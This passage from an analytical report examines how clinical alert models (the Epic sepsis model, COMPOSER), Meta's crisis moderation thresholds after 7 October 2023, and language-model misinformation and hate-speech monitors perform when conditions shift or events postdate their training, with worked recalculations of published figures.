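Other evidence suggests that the loss was small. When Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before staff had ordered any antibiotics, fluids or tests that suggest sepsis, the model caught only 20% of sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model alerted staff a median of 0 minutes ahead at two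 county emergency departments in 2023. However, Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomized trial at one hospital in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff used the Epic score.

The model was triggering alerts at Michigan again before the hospital moved to a new version in late 2024.

### COMPOSER, a model that can abstain

Switching off alerts removes them for every patient, including those for whom the model is still accurate. COMPOSER, a model built by Shashikumar and colleagues, instead marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate, one patient and one hour at a time. It works in three steps.

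The first step reduces the weight of old measurements. If δ is the number of hours since a nurse or laboratory last measured something, COMPOSER multiplies the value by

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × δ / 24)))

where training sets α separately for each type of measurement. A new measurement has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as it ages. With α at its starting value of 1, a day-old measurement has a weight of 0.54. A neural network then compresses the patient's data into a shorter list of numbers.

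The second step compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. For each set, COMPOSER calculates how different the new patient is from the examples, then finds the share of examples that are at least as atypical. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER marks the patient as indeterminate. Otherwise the patient's data go to the third step, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues chose the reference examples partly by how much data was missing and how well the model had performed on them. The test is therefore stricter than a comparison with all the training data, because it checks whether a patient resembles cases on which the model performed well.

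Researchers trained COMPOSER at one hospital system and tested it there and at another, on 515,720 patients in all. It abstained on about 20% of hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis got no prediction at any point when a warning would have been useful. In the second system's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs.

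That reduction of about 85% may overstate the benefit of abstaining, because the ordinary network lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements as well as its ability to abstain. The ordinary network's figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a precision of 23%, but with the reported false positive rate of 33% and a prevalence of 3%, precision could not exceed 9% even with perfect recall.

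COMPOSER's test data end in February 2020, so they do not show how it would have performed in the following weeks. Its design suggests that abstaining would have helped with only some COVID-19 patients. It might have labeled a patient with an unusual combination of measurements indeterminate. But if a patient's fever, breathing and blood pressure resembled those of earlier sepsis patients, COMPOSER would have accepted the case and could have raised an alert. An abstention test that checks only inputs cannot detect that familiar symptoms have a new cause, which is the change Finlayson and colleagues describe.

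### What abstaining leaves to staff

When few measurements are available, a model may give a low score to a patient who is becoming seriously ill, which may falsely reassure staff. Marking the case as indeterminate avoids this, but someone still has to assess the patient. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat these patients differently from those with low scores. They suggest grouping these patients by risk score and amount of missing data, so that staff could, for example, order more laboratory tests for some of them. They also propose tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases to help decide when to update the model.

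Telling staff about every abstention could cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms. At the rates above, a 20-bed intensive care unit, with 480 patient-hours a day, would get about 142 false alarms a day from the ordinary network and about 21 from COMPOSER. But COMPOSER also abstains on roughly a quarter of the hours for intensive care patients without sepsis, or about 120 a day, so staff would get almost as many abstention notices as the false alarms it had removed. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief on AI for radiology, warns that unnecessary notices of low confidence could add to clinicians' mental workload and reduce their trust.

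COMPOSER's later use in San Diego suggests that the number of alerts can stay manageable. From December 2022 to April 2023 it produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and in over half of cases the nurse chose the response "Will Notify MD Immediately". Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived over those five months than would have without it. If so, switching off COMPOSER would lead to more than four additional deaths a month, far more than pausing a weak model would. But the estimate is uncertain. Only about nine of the 22 reflect the observed fall in mortality among patients with sepsis, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The rest come from a statistical forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. The study was not randomized, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

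### How hospitals now decide

Hospitals can now adjust an updated version of the Epic model to their own patients, though more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated version at four health systems after each had tuned it on local records. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If thresholds vary this much between hospitals, a sudden change in one hospital's patients could make its threshold unsuitable too.

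Muting repeated alerts is a milder response than a pause, but it can hide correct alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version at three hospitals near Boston without showing its scores to staff. At a threshold of 25, it produced about 24 false alerts for each true one when they judged every prediction separately. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alert often silenced a later, correct one.

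Formal rules for reviewing a model are still uncommon, and the reviews can be slow. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example with quarterly reviews, in which the hospital must revalidate the model if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or AUROC falls below 0.72. The original Epic model would have failed the AUROC test at Michigan before the pandemic. But a quarterly review could easily have come too late for the surge in alerts, which took about four weeks to develop. For unexpected events, Finlayson and colleagues recommend open channels for clinicians to report problems, and either temporarily deactivating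 the model or retraining it, depending on the cause.

Finding the cause is difficult while the alerts are on. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks false in the records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) identifies this as a general problem in evaluating medical AI after deployment. A hospital can avoid it by pausing the alerts while the model keeps scoring patients in the background, because staff can't react to scores they don't see. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study kept the original Epic model running this way after they replaced it. A hospital that pauses alerts during an emergency could do the same, then use the hidden scores and the patients' outcomes to choose a new threshold before turning the alerts back on.

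## Meta's lower removal thresholds after 7 October 2023

When violent posts surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds so that its classifiers would remove more posts, whereas Michigan's hospital had responded to a surge of alerts by pausing its monitor. Most of the public information about Meta's change comes from two Oversight Board rulings of December 2023, *Al-Shifa Hospital* and *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. The Board is an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts, and its rulings on those posts bind the company.

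### The emergency measures

The attack killed an estimated 1,200 people in Israel, and the attackers took about 240 hostages. By mid-December, Israel's military response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza. In the first three days after the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in Hebrew or Arabic, according to L'Orient Today.

According to the Oversight Board, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds of classifiers that enforce its policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. It reduced the risk of missing violations, especially where Meta had too few reviewers, but increased the risk of removing harmless posts.

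Meta also relied on its Media Matching Service banks, which store videos and images that staff have already assessed. When a specialist team decided that a video broke the rules, software removed matching copies automatically, without estimating whether each one was harmful. A single decision can therefore remove thousands of copies at once, even if it is mistaken or outdated.

Meta normally adds a "strike" to a user's account when it removes their content, and repeated strikes can lead to restrictions or suspension. It withheld strikes for removals made through the banks. This protected people who had shared a banned video to condemn it, although Meta still removed their posts.

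### The thresholds that newspapers reported

The rulings don't give the thresholds, but The Wall Street Journal reported figures for a related system, Instagram's filters for hostile comments. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and a colleague, describes how managers strengthened these filters twice, the second time only in the Palestinian territories. According to Ynetnews' summary of the article, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the threshold was first lowered from 80% to 40% across the region, then to 25% for Palestinians. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) also gives 80% as the standard threshold and 25% as the Palestinian one. These figures are for comments, so they don't show what threshold applied to either of the videos the Board ruled on.

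A threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If scores are calibrated, removing a comment that scores p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong removal, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed violation. A threshold t minimizes the total cost if

cost of a wrong removal / cost of a missed violation = t / (1 − t)

Under the formula, a threshold of 80% means that a wrong removal counts as four times as bad as a missed violation. At 40% it counts as two-thirds as bad, and at 25%, one-third. Meta may not have chosen its thresholds this way, but the formula shows how large the change was.

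Higher prevalence could justify a lower threshold without any change in these costs. By the odds correction described earlier, a comment that scored 40% would be 80% likely to break the rules if the odds of a violation had risen sixfold, and a comment that scored 25% would be 80% likely to do so if they had risen twelvefold. Ynetnews reports that a Meta spokesperson gave a similar reason for the second reduction, saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company lowered the threshold to match its results in other regions. The same article mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but the correction requires the change in the share of comments that broke the rules, which can't be worked out from that increase.

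The correction also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the new comments as on the old ones. That is doubtful here. According to The Intercept, an independent audit commissioned by Meta had already concluded that the company's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. If a classifier often confuses harmless and hostile comments in a dialect, lowering its threshold adds many false positives for each extra violation it catches.

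Meta acknowledged internally in October that it had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. Lowering that classifier's threshold would have had no effect on those comments. A threshold change that nominally covers all languages can therefore affect speakers of two languages very differently. *Israel/OPT* (Paul, 2024) reported that Meta also had a system for evaluating its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

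### What 300 extra removals might contain

Suppose a platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 and removes 300 more posts, with a mean score of 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, about 180 of these posts break the rules and the other 120 are removed wrongly. The platform might accept that error rate in an emergency.

But the event may also have made the classifier miscalibrated. Perhaps most footage of wounded people that reached it in peacetime came from users who wanted to shock, whereas many of the new videos come from witnesses. If only 30% of the 300 posts break the rules, 90 removals are right and 210 are wrong. The platform's records would show 300 removals with a mean score of 0.6 whether or not the classifier was still calibrated.

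Reviewers could tell the two cases apart in less than an hour by checking a random sample of 50 of the extra removals at a minute per post, if they understood the language and the context. They would expect to find about 30 violations if the scores were still calibrated and about 15 if they were not, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Appeals also provide evidence, but only if a person decides them.

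### The Al-Shifa video

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including a child with a severe head injury, and its caption blamed the Israeli army. Meta's automated systems removed the video under the policy on violent and graphic content. Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers had high confidence that the video broke the rules. No person reviewed the video at either stage.

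The policy banned videos that showed internal organs outside a medical setting, but let adults view images of violent death behind a warning screen. After the Board chose the case, Meta said it could not tell whether organs were visible and called the video borderline. It added that even if they were visible, it should have left the video up with a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. Meta accepts in *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) that the removal was an error.

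The classifiers may have correctly recognized extreme injuries and still led to the wrong decision, because the right decision also depended on why the user had posted the video. The Board found that Meta's systems did not appear able to add a warning screen to such a video when its context called for one. It was also unclear whether they could send the video to a reviewer. A second decision based on a classifier score was unlikely to correct the mistake, because it would also be made without information about the user's reason for posting.

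The case is weaker evidence against the lower threshold. If the video scored high enough for Meta to reject an appeal automatically, it might also have exceeded the old removal threshold. The Board said only that the lower threshold may have made the problem worse. But the case shows that rejecting appeals automatically can hide errors, because if no person overturns removals, a platform's count of successful appeals will stay low however many removals are wrong.

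### The hostage video

The second video shows a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they take her away on a motorbike. About a week after the attack, a Facebook user posted a version of it, urging people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta had already put the footage in a matching bank, and its systems removed the post without giving the user a strike.

The removal followed Meta's policy at the time, which banned third-party footage showing the moment of a designated terrorist attack on visible victims, even when shared to condemn the attack. Meta wanted to protect the hostages' dignity and prevent people from using such videos to celebrate Hamas. The Board agreed that this policy was appropriate during the first week, when there were serious fears that Hamas would broadcast executions or torture.

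The reasons for sharing the footage soon changed. Families began to use it in campaigns for the hostages' release, and this video was part of a campaign by the woman's own family. From about 16 October, the Israeli government showed compilations to journalists. Others shared the footage to answer claims that the attacks had not happened. Meta noticed the change and revised its rules in stages:

| Date in 2023 | Rule for footage of the kidnappings shared to inform or condemn |
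|---|---|
| 7 October | Meta removes it, whatever the purpose |
| 13 October | Meta announces a wider temporary ban on content that clearly identifies hostages |
| About 20 October | Meta allows it behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" list |
| 16 November | Meta allows it from all accounts, but only in posts made after this date |
| 5 December | Meta announces the exception to the public |

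This is concept drift in the narrow sense. On 1 November, an ordinary user who shared the video to support the family broke the rules, but a cross-check account that did the same did not. On 17 November, the ordinary user was allowed to post it too. The footage was identical each time, so a classifier given only the video could not have classified all three posts correctly. A matching bank would also have kept removing copies until someone changed its instructions.

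The 16 November cut-off also left earlier removals in place. The user in this case had posted the video in October, and Meta restored it only after the Board selected the case. Meta's *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023) attributes the reversal to updated policy guidance.

The delay had more to do with the number of reviewers than with software. Cross-check guarantees additional human review for listed accounts before Meta acts on their posts. Meta began with those accounts because it was unsure it had enough reviewers to apply the exception to everyone. The Board accepted a gradual introduction in principle, but criticized the use of cross-check to give selected users more permissive rules, because Meta had described the program as a way to prevent mistakes. It also found the process too slow. Ordinary users waited almost four weeks longer than listed accounts for the exception, and Meta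 took another 19 days to announce it.

### Speed against human review

Meta's argument for lower thresholds is that when posts arrive faster than reviewers can read them, a high threshold leaves many violations online, and a video of an execution can spread widely within hours. In a reply to a United Nations working group on business and human rights, Meta said that it does not introduce temporary measures lightly, knows they can limit harmless or even helpful content, and tries to keep them time-limited and proportionate to the risks.

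The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions. But it argued that the risks in November differed from those in the first days, when terrorists were using social media to broadcast their atrocities. Journalists had limited access to Gaza, so videos by residents were an important source of news and possible evidence of war crimes. Removing them could also deprive people there of information they needed for their safety. A warning screen would have protected unwilling viewers while restricting everyone else much less. Meta withheld strikes against users' accounts, but that did not restore the lost information.

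Meta's argument is strong for the first days of the attack and for videos made by the attackers, but much weaker for the hospital video. By then Meta had had a month to move reviewers to the conflict, and it chose to let software decide the appeal as well as the removal.

The public evidence doesn't show how many of the extra removals were wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from over 60 countries, but says they are not necessarily representative. The lower thresholds applied to posts from Israel and Gaza, so they cannot explain all of these cases. The Intercept found that Instagram had hidden a comment that contained only three Palestinian flags. Meta said it hid the flag only in contexts that broke its rules. A filter with a 25% threshold would be expected to produce false positives like this, but nothing published links the comment to that threshold.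 To measure the effect, Meta would have to publish the results of human review for a random sample of the posts it removed only because of the lower thresholds.

### A temporary measure with no end date

Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but it had not restored the old ones by 11 December, 65 days after the attack. Users can't see a threshold, and staff see only a steady flow of removals, so there may be little pressure to raise it again once the conditions that justified lowering it have faded.

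In the hostage ruling, the Board repeated earlier advice that Meta should announce how long exceptions to its rules will last and when they will expire. That advice concerned exceptions that allow more speech, but the case for announcing an end date is at least as strong when Meta lowers its threshold for removing content, because the people affected have no other way to learn about the change.

Nobody can predict how long a war will last, and a fixed end date could restore the old threshold in the middle of a new surge. An operator could avoid this by having the lower threshold expire after, say, two weeks unless someone renews it. If each renewal required a fresh sample of human-reviewed removals, the operator would also find out whether the scores were still calibrated.

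Meta accepted both rulings but said it would provide no further updates, because the Board had made no formal recommendations. A spokesperson said the company would not make concrete policy changes to its automated moderation system, according to The Daily Beast's *Meta Oversight Board Reverses Decision to Take Down 2 Israel-Hamas Videos*. In later advice on the Arabic word "shaheed", the Board recommended that Meta explain how it sets the thresholds for ignoring a post, sending it to a reviewer or removing it. Meta listed this recommendation as complete in its report on the second half of 2024. Such an explanation could help users understand the ordinary system, but they wouldn't learn from it when an emergency threshold was in force.

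### Conflicts in 2025 and 2026

Meta did not change its thresholds during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* reports that Meta had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, a framework for responding to such events, but that this led to no changes in automated moderation. Meta said it used "existing models and thresholds". It is unclear whether the existing thresholds for Israel were the ones from before October 2023.

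The Board's case concerned an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, which a Facebook page posing as a news source had posted as live footage. The video received more than 700,000 views. A misinformation classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but none of them reviewed it, because Meta regularly flags more posts than they can check. Six users also reported the video, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. A lower threshold would have lengthened the fact-checkers' queue without helping to catch this video, which the classifier had already flagged. The Board recommended that the crisis protocol include a way to assign staff and other resources to finding dangerous misinformation quickly.

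Meta (2026) announced a phased move to AI-led enforcement in March, which it expects to reduce wrongful removals and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. It plans to deploy the new systems once they consistently outperform its current methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. The early results it reported cover scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and stolen accounts. Success on these tasks is only weak evidence of how well the systems would handle war footage, where the right decision can depend on who is sharing a video and why.

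The Board's co-chairs welcomed the plan but asked for evidence of that kind. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different conflict zones, and to ensure that safeguards keep pace with fast-moving crises. The Board has since had early, confidential access to the new system and is using what it learned in a study of moderation by language models. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced the study in October. Its list of known risks includes whether such a system can be trusted to protect human rights in a crisis, and the Board invites proposals for testing and auditing such systems.

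## Language models as judges of events they were not trained on

The filters that Justen and colleagues tested could not represent words outside a fixed list. Monitors built on large language models can, because they break unfamiliar words into familiar pieces. They have also learned from far more text than any newspaper's archive holds. But that text ends at the knowledge cutoff, and a monitor may have to judge posts about later events.

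### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces raided Caracas around 2 am on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Almost eight hours later, the magazine asked several chatbots why this had happened. The free version of ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers, also rejected the premise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

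The ChatGPT version that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not have mentioned the raid. The cutoff doesn't fully explain its wrong answer, because ChatGPT can also search the web. When Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so AI companies use automated routing to decide which questions need it, but they don't disclose how the routing works. Marcus found the problem gone within a couple of hours and suspects that OpenAI patched it. Both accounts could be right, since a patch could have changed when ChatGPT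 searches.

Perplexity's explanation is more relevant to monitors. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and CJR says this led the system to spend less computing power on the answer. A monitor therefore seems to have wrongly flagged a question about a real event. This is only one flag, though, and it is unclear whether the news itself triggered it.

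### From a wrong answer to a wrong flag

Apart from that flag, these were chatbots answering WIRED's questions rather than monitoring a stream of posts, so we can only infer that a monitor would make the same mistake. The inference is stronger for misinformation monitors than for hate speech monitors, which can usually recognize an insult without knowing whether Maduro is in prison. A misinformation monitor needs to know that to judge a post announcing his capture. If it had the same training data as ChatGPT and no search, it could flag true reports as false just as thousands of people began to post them.

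*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a language model that classified a video of a real construction accident as fake because it rated the injury as highly improbable. Another false positive arose partly because the model treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date. These are single cases, and a knowledge cutoff may not have caused either. But major events are often improbable too, so a monitor that treats improbable reports as false is likely to do badly when one happens.

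Operators cannot always learn a model's training cutoff by asking it. Grok 4's answer was November 2023, a year earlier than the date given by its maker, xAI. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests for the point after which a model's answers about events get worse, supports xAI's date.

### Full Fact's tests of breaking claims

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims it was about to publish articles on. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. It doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

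In most of these errors, the chatbots accepted something false, whereas ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro was to deny a real event. Grok said an AI-generated image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire was real. Grok and ChatGPT both said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT named a street and the date of an earlier post. In a misinformation monitor, errors like these would be false negatives. The pattern partly reflects the choice of questions. Full Fact was studying how chatbots respond to misinformation, so its test offered few chances to catch one denying a real event.

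Full Fact asked the questions again after publishing its articles. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window now got it right. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real, even though a correction was online.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the ordinary apps. This matters less for monitors, because companies that build a monitor on another firm's model normally use a developer interface too. OpenAI also pointed out, more persuasively, that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. Some of the errors may therefore be weak evidence of how well the models judge pictures. Google added that the models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. However, Google ran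 that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when its website may have been able to find the published fact checks.

### Judges tested on material from after their cutoff

No published experiment seems to have given a moderation model true posts about events after its training cutoff and counted how many it flagged. The closest test is *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which measured how well language models can detect scientific references invented by a language model. Some conferences now screen submissions for such references. Most of the models wrongly flagged genuine papers more often when the papers had appeared after the model's cutoff. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of these newer papers, compared with 41.1% of the genuine papers in a main test set drawn mostly from 2021 to 2023. The model thus already tended to treat unfamiliar papers as invented, and it did so more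 often with papers from after its cutoff.

Kim and colleagues also tried reminding models of their cutoff in the prompt. GPT-5.1 then answered "uncertain" far more often, and it wrongly flagged none of the recent papers on which it gave a definite answer. As with COMPOSER in hospitals, someone would still have to check the uncertain cases.

A test with real news gives lower error rates. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) gave GPT-4o 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, after its cutoff, of which 342 were real and 254 fake. GPT-4o classified 74.5% of them correctly, whereas answering "real" every time would have scored 57.4%. The paper does not split the errors by type, but its figures are enough to do so. GPT-4o made 152 errors and had an F1 of 0.685. With that many errors, neither the F1 for real items nor the average over both classes could be so low, so the figure must be for fake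 items. It follows that

fakes caught = (0.685 × 152) / (2 × (1 − 0.685)) ≈ 165

GPT-4o therefore missed 89 fakes, or 35%, and wrongly flagged 63 real items, or 18%. When language models debated each item before giving a verdict, accuracy rose to 83.9%. By the same calculation, they missed 25% of fakes and wrongly flagged 9% of real items.

Without a matching test on older news, we cannot tell how much of the 18% was due to the cutoff. Some of the items may not have required new knowledge. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could often check newly published claims with old information, because the claims concerned historical events or established policies. A test set that mixes such claims with real surprises will understate how badly a model does on the surprises.

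In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence available to each model. They wrote 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, with roughly equal numbers of real, fake and ambiguous ones, and supplied the titles, sources and dates of web pages as evidence. GPT-5.2, which has a cutoff of August 2025, labelled 47.6% of claims correctly when the evidence stopped three days before the event. Xu and colleagues regard this score as a measure of guessing. Accuracy rose to 76.3% with evidence up to the day of the headline, and three more days of evidence raised it only to 77.3%. The test doesn't divide the day of the headline into hours, so it cannot show how a monitor would do before the first reports appear.

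They also scored whether models answered "ambiguous" when the evidence could not settle a claim. With only the early evidence, that was the right answer for 84% of claims. GPT-5.2 labeled 81% of all claims correctly, while Llama-3.3-70B labeled only 24% correctly because it kept calling claims real or fake. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, so GPT-5.2's accuracy alone is not impressive. But its F1, averaged equally over the three labels, was 0.64, about twice what that strategy would achieve. GPT-5.2 therefore also recognized many of the claims that the early evidence did settle.

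### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

*Hatevolution* tests whether language models recognize hate speech equally well in posts from different years. The researchers asked 20 models to classify English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset as "respectful" or "toxic". GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 for 2017 to 0.603 for 2022. Over this period, most models' scores fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones.

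The researchers suggest that models rely too much on old meanings of words. For example, "gammon" once referred only to ham but has also become a political insult in Britain. GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff cannot explain its decline, because the cutoff is October 2023 and every post is older.

A change in the mix of posts explains most of the decline. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, which is what a model would score if it always answered "not hateful". Such a model finds every harmless post, so its recall for that class is 1 and its precision is simply the share of posts that are harmless, h. Therefore

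F1 on harmless posts = 2h / (1 + h), and h = F1 / (2 − F1)

This model did not recognize a single hateful post in either year, yet its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022. Harmless posts must therefore have grown from about 50% of the sample to about 71%, with hateful posts making up the rest.

The same change lowers F1 on hateful posts. The following calculation is not in the paper. GPT-4o's two F1 scores for 2017 fit a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. If these rates never changed and a share p of the posts were hateful, its F1 on hateful posts would be

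F1 = (2 × 0.8p) / (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) + p)

| Year | Share of posts that are hateful | Reported F1 | F1 with 2017 error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.713 | 0.701 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.674 | 0.665 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.631 | 0.644 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.603 | 0.635 |

The changing mix alone would have lowered F1 by 0.127, which is 80% of the reported drop of 0.159. It would explain nearly all of the drop for mT0-large, the model the paper uses to illustrate the trend. That model's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.505 to 0.381, and it would have fallen to 0.383 if its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels.

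GPT-4o's remaining decline comes from false positives. It missed about 20% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, but its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. This is weak evidence that the model performs worse on newer language. The 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, 60 of them harmless, in which case the difference amounts to about four posts. The false positive rate had already reached about 36% in 2018, and it did not rise steadily afterwards.

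GPT-3.5-turbo's results show a possible cutoff effect, though it could easily be chance. The model's training cutoff, September 2021, is the only one listed in the paper that falls before 2022. Judging by the F1 scores, its accuracy fell from 55% on posts from 2021 to 51% on posts from 2022, while GPT-4o's fell from 70% to 69%. But GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy had already varied between 52% and 55% on posts from 2018 to 2021.

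### New words in familiar sentences

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* tests the effect of new vocabulary alone. It uses 341 pairs of sentences in which the second replaces one word with a newly coined term, such as "doomscrolling". The new terms date from 2020 to 2023. Both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, so a model should give them the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective, the toxicity service used in comment sections.

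This experiment avoids the problem of the changing mix because it compares two versions of the same sentence. But it has no control in which a familiar synonym replaces the word, and some models may change their labels after almost any edit. The results by year also show no sign of a cutoff effect. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its label in 12.4% of pairs with terms from 2020 and in the same share of pairs with terms from 2022, which was after its training cutoff.

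The sentences are also mostly harmless. OpenAI's moderation service never changed its label, and the paper notes that this happens when a model gives every text the same label. If that label was "harmless", the service's average F1 of 0.484 implies that only about 6% of the sentences, or 21 of 341, were hateful. The label changes therefore mostly concern false flags, and are very weak evidence of how much hate speech a new word could help people hide.

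The paper concludes more broadly that standard hate speech benchmarks are a poor guide to performance as language changes. It ranks the models on four fixed benchmarks and on its own two experiments, then correlates the rankings. The eight correlations range from −0.31 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no relationship and don't show that models with high benchmark scores do worse over time. Strong agreement is unlikely, however, because the highest upper limit is 0.53.

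The researchers contrast this with the fixed benchmarks, whose rankings have an average correlation of 0.36 with one another. But four of those six correlations also have intervals that include zero, and one pair of benchmarks with a correlation of 0.86 raises the average considerably. The ranking from the first experiment also depends on F1 scores that the changing mix affected. An operator has good reason to test a monitor on recent posts, but these correlations add little to that case.

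### Search as a remedy

The *LiveFact* results suggest that same-day evidence can make up for much of a model's missing knowledge of recent events. A monitor with a search tool could find such evidence itself, but only if it searches. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether eight language models would search, using cases in which people had died or left office between February and June 2026, after all the models' cutoffs.

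They asked about each change directly and indirectly. A direct question might be whether Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who died in March, was alive. The indirect version was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book, with no mention of Hoare. They kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts with search switched off. If the model left the person out once it could search, its search had probably found the change.

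At high reasoning effort, the models nearly always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly. With their makers' own search tools, their accuracy was a median of 27.5 percentage points lower on the indirect questions. To find out why, Phukan and colleagues ran the models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75% of the failures on deaths occurred because the model ran no search that could have revealed the death. Yet the instructions gave the date and the model's cutoff, and said to search before answering anything time-sensitive.

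A monitor's task is more like the indirect question. Someone who appeals for money after an earthquake doesn't ask whether the earthquake happened, so nothing in the post prompts the monitor to check. But these experiments measured recommendations, and failure rates for monitoring could be quite different.

More reasoning made the models search more. With the shared tool, GPT-5.4's accuracy on indirect questions about deaths rose from 35.5% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort, where it ran a median of 16 searches per question. At that rate, the imagined platform with 1,000,000 posts a day would need 16 million daily searches, or about 174,000 if its monitor checked only the 10,890 posts it flagged. Checking only flagged posts could clear many false flags, but it would not help with harmful posts that the monitor had failed to flag.

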